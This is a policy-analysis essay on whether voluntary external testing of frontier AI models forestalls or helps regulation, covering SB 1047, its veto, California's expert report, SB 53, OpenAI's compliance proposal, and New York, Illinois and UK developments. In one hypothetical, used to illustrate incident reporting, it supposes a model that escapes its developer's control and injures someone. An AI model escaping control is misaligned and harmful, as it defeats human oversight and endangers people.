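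Which companies signed testing agreements is better evidence of motive than when they signed. Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement as OpenAI on the same day, although it had already said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google and Meta opposed the bill and were not part of the announcement. If signing had been mainly a tactic against SB 1047, Anthropic would have had less reason to sign than Google or Meta. But four companies are a small sample, and Google and Meta could have expected to benefit from any political goodwill the others earned.

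Altman's remark that such testing should happen "at the national level" is the best evidence that OpenAI drew a political lesson from the agreement. The company's letter the week before had made the same argument about regulation. But SB 1047 would not have created a state body to test models, and US AISI could have tested OpenAI's models under the agreement while California enforced the bill. The remark was therefore a better argument against a state testing programme, which nobody had proposed, than against the bill.

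Legislators and the governor would also have struggled to judge how useful the agreements were. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, told GZERO Media that the public did not know how much access the government was getting or whether it could ask for a release to be delayed. Ball considered such private arrangements a troubling way to make policy. His criticism applies equally to using the agreements as a reason to reject the bill, since outsiders could not compare the agreements' terms with the bill's requirements.

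### Whether the bill only asked companies to keep their promises

Wiener used the companies' promises to argue for the bill. The chief executives of Meta, Google and OpenAI had all "volunteered to testing and that's what this bill asks them to do", he told reporters, according to the NZ Herald. In legislative hearings he argued that a promise was not enough because nobody knew who would be running the companies in one year or five, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

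The Assembly committee's analysis used the same reasoning. It described the bill's requirements as "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The committee was therefore citing voluntary practice as a reason to pass the law, which is the opposite of what the forestalling hypothesis predicts. This supports the rival possibility that voluntary testing makes a practice easier to codify.

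On 22 August, the day after OpenAI's letter, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) sent Newsom and the leaders of the legislature their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that developers, including OpenAI, had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in their commitments to the White House and at Seoul. They said the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping those commitments and hold them accountable if they did not. They thought OpenAI's opposition raised questions about how strong its commitments were.

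As an example of why a company's word might not be enough, they wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that in that case Microsoft had released an early version to a few thousand users without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly, and that companies could not be trusted to follow their own procedures when money and reputation were at stake.

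Wiener was right about testing, but the promises covered only part of the bill. The companies had not promised to hire an auditor every year or to pay penalties and damages. In Seoul they had pledged to hold back models that were too risky, but each company could set its own threshold. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable.

A promise to test does not commit a company to accept liability for what the tests miss. Suppose a developer tests a model in good faith and finds nothing alarming, but criminals later use the model to attack a power grid and cause $600 million of damage. The developer has kept its promise, but under SB 1047 the attorney general could still have sued, and a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer lost, it could have owed damages many times larger than the cost of its tests.

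Critics quoted by the NZ Herald objected that the bill would add new liability and expose companies to lawsuits from the attorney general. Wiener's reply does not address this objection. It works better against Meta's complaint that the tests did not exist, because Meta had itself promised to test its models. Meta could still argue that existing tests were too unreliable to decide a lawsuit, but that complaint is narrower, and the reasonable-care standard partly addresses it.

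The bill would also have given careful developers some protection. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, how closely it had followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. No single factor would have settled the case, but a company that had let US AISI examine its model and had fixed the problems the institute found would have had useful evidence in its defence. The law could therefore have encouraged voluntary external testing without requiring it.

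Because SB 1047 combined testing with liability, a company's opposition to the bill is weak evidence that it objected to compulsory testing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech" and was what worried the companies. If Gandhi was right, they would probably have fought the bill even if none of them had ever let an outsider test a model.

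## What the SB 1047 veto and California's 2025 expert report said about testing

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message to the state Senate is the most direct evidence of whether voluntary testing helped to stop the bill. In it, Newsom (2024) never mentioned tests that developers had run or allowed, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Anyone who thinks voluntary testing caused the veto has to argue that it influenced him in ways he did not state.

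### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold of computing power and cost, and thought the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". For example, a company that spent $5 million training a model to design viruses would have had no duties under the bill.

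This is an argument for a broader law or one with a different target. It does not support leaving testing to the companies, because the agreements US AISI had signed a month earlier had the same gap, covering only major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His focus on how a system is used suits harms such as unfair hiring decisions, where the danger depends on the system's job. It suits the harms in SB 1047 less well, since someone planning a biological attack might get help from an ordinary chatbot.

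Newsom's third objection was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a study of what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading. But SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence by making developers test their models and record the tests in detail, a point Newsom did not discuss.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on several other points, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences, and that the state might need to act alone if Congress did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found Newsom's call for safety protocols hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill's main effect would have been to require them. That call also suggests that Newsom did not think voluntary testing had made a law unnecessary.

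Newsom came closest to mentioning voluntary testing when he said that US AISI was developing guidance on national security risks. Opponents had asked California to wait for federal guidance, so he may have taken the point from their letters. But US AISI could have written guidance without access to any unreleased model. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), issued the same day, describes how the state's emergency services office was working with frontier developers to analyse risks to energy infrastructure. That work did not involve outsiders testing the developers' models, as far as the announcement describes it.

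### Reasons he may have left out

Newsom's veto message listed expert work already under way but did not mention that two leading developers had agreed to give US AISI their new models for testing. The omission is informative because the agreements would have fit in that list and had been in the news for a month. He may have thought that they did not help his case, or that citing them would make him look too trusting of the companies.

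Newsom's public explanation of the veto was probably incomplete. Twelve days earlier, at a Salesforce conference, he had talked much more about competition. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). In the veto message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not say he feared losing the state's lead. Bloomberg's account does not mention voluntary testing either.

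Eight of Governor Newsom's fellow California Democrats in the U.S. House also wrote to him on 15 August to urge a veto (Roll Call, 2024). They said the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit" (Government Technology, *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*).

Four days later two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly and copied Newsom. They argued that the evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped", that the bill put speculative misuse ahead of misuse already happening, and that the state should defer to Congress. Like the letter, Newsom's veto message demanded evidence and emphasized "demonstrable risks", but he rejected the idea that California had no role. Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren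 Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework should rest on "empirical data". She and Eshoo may have influenced him, but their letter relied on the work of Congress and federal agencies and did not cite developers' voluntary tests.

Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Newsom told the newspaper that the decision on a bill like SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call was".

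The Transformer opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* added that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist. But Newsom did not always side with the industry. That year he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered a simpler explanation for the veto in KQED's *California Blinks*. Officials could not predict the bill's effects and heard many people in the industry call it dangerous, so a veto may have looked safer.

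Any of these pressures could have led to the veto even if no outsider had ever tested a frontier model. Voluntary testing might have helped Newsom feel that a year's delay was safe, but none of his known statements support that, so the veto is weak evidence that voluntary testing forestalls regulation.

Senator Scott Wiener raised the developers' voluntary commitments in his office's response to the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He called them "admirable" but said that they "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Aguirre (2024), the head of the Future of Life Institute, repeated the supporters' argument that the bill only held the largest companies to testing they had already promised. Both are stronger responses to the companies than to Newsom, who had not defended voluntary commitments and wanted enforceable consequences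 himself.

Wiener also complained that the governor's office had raised none of its criticisms while he could still change the bill. Newsom could have asked for a different threshold if that had been his real objection, but he generally did not comment on pending bills, so his silence that summer is weak evidence of his motives.

### What the expert report recommended

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). But the group sought criticism from the bill's supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed a draft. It published that draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and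 released the final report on 17 June.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not argue for or against any particular legislation. It offers legislators principles under the motto "trust but verify". Under that motto, officials should draw on the expertise of developers, who know their own models best, but independent people should be able to check developers' claims.

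Bommasani and colleagues called third-party risk assessment "essential". They distinguished it from tests by the developer (first-party) and by the developer's contractors (second-party). Third-party assessment can draw on thousands of evaluators with more varied backgrounds than a company's own team, and these evaluators are more independent if they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By that standard, much voluntary external testing is only second-party, as when OpenAI pays testers, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and requires its approval before they publish.

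The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also recommended informing the public about how thorough and independent each outside test was. Developers would disclose how much time testers had with a model before release, how deep their access was, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could reveal. With this information, legislators could tell a hurried test from a thorough one and would be less likely to accept the hurried one as a reason to drop a bill.

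Bommasani and colleagues suggested that states could use federal AI institutions' infrastructure and expertise to run standardised risk evaluations. California would then not have to build its own laboratory or hire scarce specialists. But US AISI, by then renamed CAISI, could test only the models that developers agreed to supply, and California could not order a federal body to work for it. The state would still depend on the voluntary agreements it was trying to improve on, unless a state law also required developers to submit their models.

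California's 2025 expert report also recommended legal protection for independent researchers. Many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor" like the one that protects people who look for security holes in software. This would help researchers test models that are already public, but it would not give them access before release, when the developer can still fix a problem before anyone is exposed to it.

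Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting of harmful incidents after release if it did enough verifiable testing beforehand and published a summary. This would reward testing without requiring it. It would also lose information, because tests before release cannot reveal everything that goes wrong once millions of people use a model. Bommasani and colleagues wanted incident reports in the first place because no safety policy prevents every harm.

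### Who decides whether a model is dangerous

Bommasani and colleagues partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They advised against relying on training compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly and efficiency gains quickly make any figure out of date. They thought compute might work best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Thresholds based on a model's risks or its effects on the public seemed more promising to them, but harder to apply.

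A threshold based on risk would make outside testing more important. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but can measure a model's dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Someone then has to test the model to find out whether the law applies. If the developer is the only one who tests it, the developer can escape the law by running a weak test and reporting a low score. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. They warned that such a law can fail because few companies conclude that it covers them.

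Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 is therefore, if anything, a reason to require outside testing. The obstacle to requiring it is that experts disagree about which evaluations to trust. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that testing by the US and UK AISIs would offer some guidance. If it did, voluntary testing would make a future law easier to write.

### The lessons from tobacco, oil and seat belts

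Bommasani and colleagues used industries that had hidden what they knew, including tobacco, to show why officials should verify companies' claims. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette makers' own research confirmed the harm. The companies publicly emphasised uncertainty and paid for research that made the science look unsettled. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. Lawsuits exposed the companies' deception and ended in a 1998 settlement that would cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

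Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argued that third-party assessment could have given policymakers better evidence and rewarded more responsible companies.

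The California Report on Frontier AI Policy did not accuse AI developers of the same motives as tobacco and oil companies, and it noted that many developers had published safety frameworks. Some commenters on the draft wanted a stronger distinction. They argued that AI companies had been more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies, and cited their safety reports and red-teaming. This is close to the argument that developers are said to make when they use voluntary testing to forestall binding regulation, but the report did not identify the commenters, who may not have worked for developers or trade associations. The final version kept both the tobacco and oil cases.

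In the seat belt case, Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968 over the car industry's opposition. By a federal estimate, belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year, and they have not made cars less useful or unaffordable. Volvo's voluntary step did not prevent a law, and may have helped bring one about by showing that the belt worked.

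### Disclosure, testing or protection for researchers

The tobacco and oil cases best support mandatory disclosure of what companies find in their own research. Outsiders could study both dangers. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and academic climate scientists reached conclusions similar to ExxonMobil's. But the public lacked proof that the companies privately agreed. An AI developer that had to publish its internal test results would find it harder to deny a danger it had already measured.

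Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that companies can distort the evidence they publish, which limits what disclosure alone can achieve. A developer could also avoid discovering problems by not looking for them. Requiring developers to disclose how much access they gave outsiders would reveal some of this neglect, but a company willing to accept the embarrassment could still refuse access.

The tobacco case also suggests that protecting independent researchers is not enough. Researchers published strong evidence against cigarettes in the 1950s, but the first federal warning came more than a decade later. For AI, a safe harbor would remove a real obstacle to research, but someone would still need the power to act on the findings.

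The historical case for mandatory testing is weaker. A seat belt protects people directly, whereas a test only produces information, so the 1968 rule is more like requiring a proven safeguard than requiring a test. Pesticides, which Bommasani and colleagues covered briefly, are a better comparison. Government agencies evaluate them through toxicity studies, reconsider them as knowledge improves and can fine people who break the rules. But toxicologists have established methods, while Bommasani and colleagues called current AI evaluation "nascent and ad hoc".

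A better argument for mandatory testing is that outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model without the company's permission, whereas anyone could buy a cigarette and study its effects. Neither a safe harbor nor a duty to disclose guarantees outsiders access before release, which may be the most useful time to find a flaw.

The choice of cases also favours early action, because the early warnings in the tobacco and oil cases proved right. Recombinant DNA, where scientists had overestimated the danger, would have been a useful counterexample. That history supports rules that officials can easily change, which Bommasani and colleagues also recommended.

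Newsom chose a disclosure law, SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) described it as building on the experts' recommendations.

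## How voluntary commitments became state law, and OpenAI's proposal to count agreements as compliance

While California's legislature was still amending SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to accept voluntary agreements as compliance with its rules, so that a voluntary arrangement would take the place of a legal duty (substitution). The bill's sponsors instead wanted to turn voluntary practice into a legal duty (codification). They argued that developers had already promised to test their models and write safety plans, so a law requiring this would add little burden.

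### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". He did not name SB 53, which was then before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

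OpenAI already qualified, or soon would, because it had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models for capabilities that affect national security and had announced the week before that it would sign the Code.

The letter is better evidence that companies use voluntary testing to argue against binding rules than anything from the fight over SB 1047. When OpenAI opposed that bill in August 2024, it did not mention its planned testing agreement. A year later, it offered such an agreement as a reason to exempt a company from the state's rules. But the letter does not show why OpenAI agreed to testing, because the company signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, before SB 53 existed.

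Lehane's wording would have made the exemption easy to get. Because either route would have been enough, a developer could have ignored the European Code and relied on CAISI alone. He also tied compliance to signing an agreement and did not say what would happen if the developer later broke the agreement or withdrew from it.

### What California would have given up

The table compares SB 53, as enacted, with the two arrangements that OpenAI wanted California to accept instead.

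| Duty | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Plan goes to EU officials, with no duty to publish it in full | None known |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None known |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for employees who work on serious risks | Basic measures, backed by a separate EU directive | None known |
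| Outside testing | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Required, with exceptions | Testing by a federal institute |
| Penalty for a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the EU's AI Act | None |
| Right to leave | None for a covered developer doing business in California | A company can leave the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it in the EU | The developer can leave |

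A CAISI agreement and SB 53 have almost nothing in common. The agreement gives government experts access to a model, which SB 53 does not require. SB 53 gives the public information about the developer and lets the state punish broken promises. Public descriptions of the CAISI agreements mention neither.

Suppose a developer signs an agreement with CAISI in January, and CAISI tests its new model in March. In June the model escapes the developer's control and injures someone. SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Under OpenAI's proposal, the January agreement would already have satisfied the state's requirements, so the developer would not have had to report the incident.

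The European Code is a much better equivalent to SB 53, because it covers most of the same ground and is a way of complying with a binding law. But *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, points out that companies make their European disclosures privately to a government agency. SB 53 requires less detail but makes companies publish it, so a journalist or a rival can compare what a developer promised with what it did without waiting for an official to act.

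California would also have depended on European officials to enforce the Code. If a developer signed the Code and then broke it, and those officials chose not to act, California could not have stepped in. The Code also offers little protection to Californians if a developer releases a model in the United States but not in Europe.

### The case for harmonisation

OpenAI's complaint about duplication was nevertheless reasonable, because a company gains nothing from writing the same safety plan several times in slightly different formats. In a summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without making anyone safer. CSIS compared nine state, European and industry frameworks and found that all of them have developers write a safety plan, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce those risks.

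Differences in incident-reporting rules create a practical problem. California generally allows 15 days, New York allows 72 hours, and the European Code has four deadlines that depend on the harm. After a serious accident, a developer might have to work out which definitions the accident met and file three reports on different days, when its safety staff were busiest.

Lehane was also right that federal testers have expertise and access to sensitive national security information that a state lacks. The academics who advised Newsom had also suggested that states use federal institutions for risk evaluations. But SB 53 did not require California to test models, so federal expertise in testing was no reason to drop the bill's rules on publication and whistleblowers.

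Two of his other arguments were weaker. He asked the state to exempt start-ups from rules that large companies could better afford to follow, but a committee had already agreed to limit the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. He also warned that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American competitors, but the same argument could be made against the European Code, which OpenAI was about to sign.

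Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubted that the company cared about harmonisation. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he called its position "very disingenuous" because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it really wanted to "make the number of bills go down". The lack of principles he describes is good evidence that OpenAI had no federal law ready to replace California's, but weaker evidence of its motive, since a company can sincerely dislike overlapping rules without having drafted better ones.

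A fairer version of OpenAI's proposal would have compared the regimes duty by duty. For example, California could have accepted a report filed in Brussels if it contained the same information and the developer sent the state a copy. SB 53 as enacted does something similar for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's duty to report incidents. The developer must still publish its safety plan and obey the rest of the act.

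### How SB 53 turned promises into duties

Supporters of SB 53 presented it as a way to hold companies to their voluntary commitments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsoring groups, told legislators that the bill would be the first law "to actually hold them accountable to those promises", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). At the same hearing on 11 September, Wiener said the large developers had all committed to take safety steps and that the bill asked them to be transparent about it. His office's press release said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

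The bill itself contained the same reasoning. Its text, as given in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, included a formal finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing risk assessment results. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, wrote with its allies that the bill's demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

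Wiener had made a similar argument for SB 1047, but it fit SB 53 better because SB 53 created no new liability for harm that a model causes. It mostly required developers to publish their practices for dealing with catastrophic risks and to follow them.

The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The newspaper counted five Bay Area companies that the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

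SB 53 makes a large developer's safety plan legally enforceable. Suppose a company's plan says that outside experts will test every major model for at least three weeks before release. If the company skips the test to beat a competitor, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Before the law, the company would have risked only embarrassment, unless someone could show that it had deceived its customers.

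But the law does not set a minimum for what the plan must contain. If the same company writes that it will "consider external testing where appropriate", it can skip every outside test without violating the plan. A legal penalty may encourage vagueness, because a company that promises more can be punished for more. Publication partly counters this, since customers and journalists can see which companies have promised little.

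Writing voluntary commitments into law also protects careful developers from competitors that cut back on safety. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's 5 September text, reproduces a letter of support in which Anthropic argued that, without a law, laboratories could face growing pressure to cut their safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals. SB 53 only partly removes that pressure, because a developer can still rewrite its plan if it publishes and explains the change.

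### What legislators removed

Between July and September, legislators removed or weakened three provisions that would have made outside scrutiny of developers more useful. The best known is the audit clause.

When the privacy committee considered the bill on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add annual audits by an independent third party. The committee approved the bill 9 to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The auditor would have had access to everything reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have identified any passages too unclear to show whether the developer had complied, which would have discouraged the vague promises that SB 53 otherwise allows.

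The audits would have started in 2030. Commenters on the expert report had said there were too few qualified assessors and no agreed standards, so the committee gave the auditing industry about four years to grow. The committee's staff argued that the state should help create a market for auditors and compared unaudited developers to students grading their own exams. Auditors would not have had to test a model, as was also true of the audits in SB 1047.

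The July text would also have required developers to disclose, for any outside assessment, how much access the assessor had before release and for how long, whether the assessor was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the work or on what the assessor could say about it. The expert report had recommended similar disclosures. By 5 September, the legislature's analysts described only a duty to report whether the developer had used third parties and whether the model had reached any of the developer's risk thresholds.

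Legislators also removed protections for outside testers. The July version of the bill would have banned contracts that stopped an outside organisation working on catastrophic risk from warning the attorney general or a federal authority about a danger. It would also have protected contractors, as well as employees, from retaliation. The final law protects only employees, so it does not give an outside tester bound by a strict non-disclosure agreement the right to go to the authorities.

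Losing the second and third provisions may matter more for voluntary testing than losing the audits. Neither provision would have forced a developer to accept outside testing, but together they would have let legislators see how good each voluntary test was and let a tester report a danger that the developer wanted to hide.

### Who asked for the audit clause to go

The Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills advance and how to amend them, probably removed the audits. It passed SB 53 with amendments on 29 August by 11 votes to 1, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). Transformer reported soon afterwards that the audits had been "nixed entirely".

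The legislature's analyses support that date. In California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September version, staff listed the other main changes since the July hearing but did not mention the audits. The 5 September analysis lists the removal of the audits among "recent amendments". But that list evidently covers both rounds of changes, because it also includes the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million, which was already in the 2 September version.

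No public source identifies who asked for the removal. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association. When the newspaper asked who had been involved in particular edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions", and nobody else at the Capitol took credit for the edits.

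Billen told the September hearing that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. But the audits had probably been removed from the bill a week earlier, so his testimony does not settle whether those negotiations led to their removal.

The published industry letters do not settle the question either. CalChamber and its allies wrote their July letter before the committee added the audits and their September letter after legislators removed them, so they had no reason to mention the audits in either. CSIS describes audit clauses in California and New York as fragile in the face of industry opposition, but it does not name a company that asked California to drop its clause.

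Circumstantial evidence suggests that industry influenced the law. Several of the changes legislators made by September matched requests in the July letter. CalChamber's coalition had objected to covering contractors, to the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, and to a ban on false statements that did not consider intent. Legislators removed the first two provisions and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They refused the coalition's request to base the law on a model's risk instead of the developer's size.

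Cost to the state is a less convincing explanation, even though it is the committee's formal concern. Developers would have paid for the audits. California's Department of Justice would have had to review summaries of them, but its published estimate of about $2 million a year was mostly for other work, such as reviewing incident reports and investigating violations.

OpenAI's letter arrived 18 days before the committee acted, so it might have contributed to the removal of the audit requirement. Lehane told Newsom that federal agencies were better equipped than a state to conduct advanced reviews, and a legislator might have concluded that audits were unnecessary. But he did not mention audits, and CAISI's tests could not have replaced them, because a test can show that a model helps with hacking but not whether the developer followed its own rules when deciding to release it. Without evidence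 that anyone in the legislature relied on the letter, the removal does not support the effect claim.

### New York and Illinois

An early version of New York's RAISE Act required independent audits, and California's privacy committee cited it in July 2025 as a reason to add audits to SB 53. After what CSIS calls "fierce opposition", legislators removed the requirement before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

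Illinois legislators started from much the same text as California and New York and kept the audit requirement. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), auditors must have suitable expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and identify material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to a state agency and the attorney general.

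| Law | Signed | Is outside model testing compulsory? | Is an outside audit compulsory? | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | No | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | No | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | No | Yes, every year | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

The New York date comes from KnowledgeLib's *US AI Regulation*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's rules on whistleblowers and disclosure to the state apply a year before its rules on frameworks and audits.

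Illinois passed its audit requirement less than a year after California dropped a weaker one. The Illinois audits begin two years earlier and cover compliance with the law, while California's auditors would have checked only the developer's own protocol. The public will also see a version of the Illinois report. In California, the developer would have kept the full report, and the attorney general would have received a summary to include in an anonymised annual review.

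California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. SB 813 covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws address the shortage of trusted assessors that had worried the privacy committee a year earlier. The clause dropped from SB 53 would have gone further by requiring developers to hire an assessor.

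### Delay, content and reach

There is little sign that voluntary practice delayed these laws. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. The longest delay that legislators explained was the wait until 2030 for California's audits, which they attributed to the auditing industry being too small. More voluntary assessment before 2025 might have shortened that wait by giving auditors experience and customers.

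Voluntary practice supplied much of the laws' content, as the July committee analysis shows. Google had published a document saying that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee's staff quoted both passages, noted that such thresholds were common among developers, and used the passages to justify requiring developers to disclose their thresholds and say when a model crossed one. The committee's original revenue threshold of $100 million also matched a figure in a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

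This is strong evidence that voluntary commitments can become law rather than forestall it. Developers' voluntary disclosures gave legislators wording, examples and a reply to anyone who called the bill impractical. If the companies had published nothing, legislators would have had to invent the requirements, and critics could have said, as they did about SB 1047's tests, that nobody knew how to meet them.

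Voluntary practice may also have limited how far the laws went, since industry groups cited it to argue for a weaker duty and got much of what they wanted. In July, CalChamber's coalition asked legislators to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on "existing transparency practices such as model cards", the documents companies already publish with a model. It wanted the law to require only a high-level summary of evaluations and of any third-party involvement. Legislators kept the report but reduced it to summaries, and in September the coalition thanked them for the change.

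That is the closest the SB 53 record comes to supporting the effect claim, although the practice was publishing documents, not letting outsiders test models. Legislators might still have made the same change for other reasons. The coalition also argued that detailed reports would help attackers and reveal trade secrets, and Newsom's veto the year before had given Wiener good reason to avoid a fight.

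The pattern across states is also ambiguous. CSIS found that modest bills mirroring industry practice have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed. Legislators may have considered existing practice sufficient, or they may have gone no further because companies fight hardest against duties that are new to them. In the second case, voluntary practice would have made laws stronger, because it would have left fewer new duties for companies to fight.

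Illinois is a partial exception to the pattern of states writing developers' voluntary commitments into law. It required developers to pay for an annual compliance audit and publish the results, which none had promised to do. OpenAI endorsed the bill.

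## The United Kingdom's access commitments and its delayed AI bill

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote some of the developers' promises into law. In 2024 the British government said it would do something similar, with a plan that dealt more directly with external testing. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and a cabinet minister was arguing against one.

### What the companies promised

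In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A company could satisfy that wording by giving officials priority access on launch day. The Bletchley statement that November did not make a firmer commitment on access.

Later accounts made the promise sound firmer. Jackson (2025) wrote in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* that nine companies had agreed with several governments that November to submit frontier models for evaluation before deployment. Yet five months after the agreement, most major developers had still not given UK AISI pre-release access. Either the developers understood the promise more loosely than the government did, or the practical arrangements took longer than anyone had said.

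The disagreement affects what a law would have changed. If the companies had promised to submit every major model before release, Parliament would only have needed to add a penalty. If they had only endorsed testing in principle, Parliament would have had to write the terms of access itself, and companies have more reason to resist a law that does that.

Sunak's government had presented testing as a step towards regulation. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the first step was to understand what advanced systems could do, and this would "then inform our regulatory framework for AI". This reasoning also gave the government a reason to delay legislation until the testers had learned more.

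### How the bill slipped

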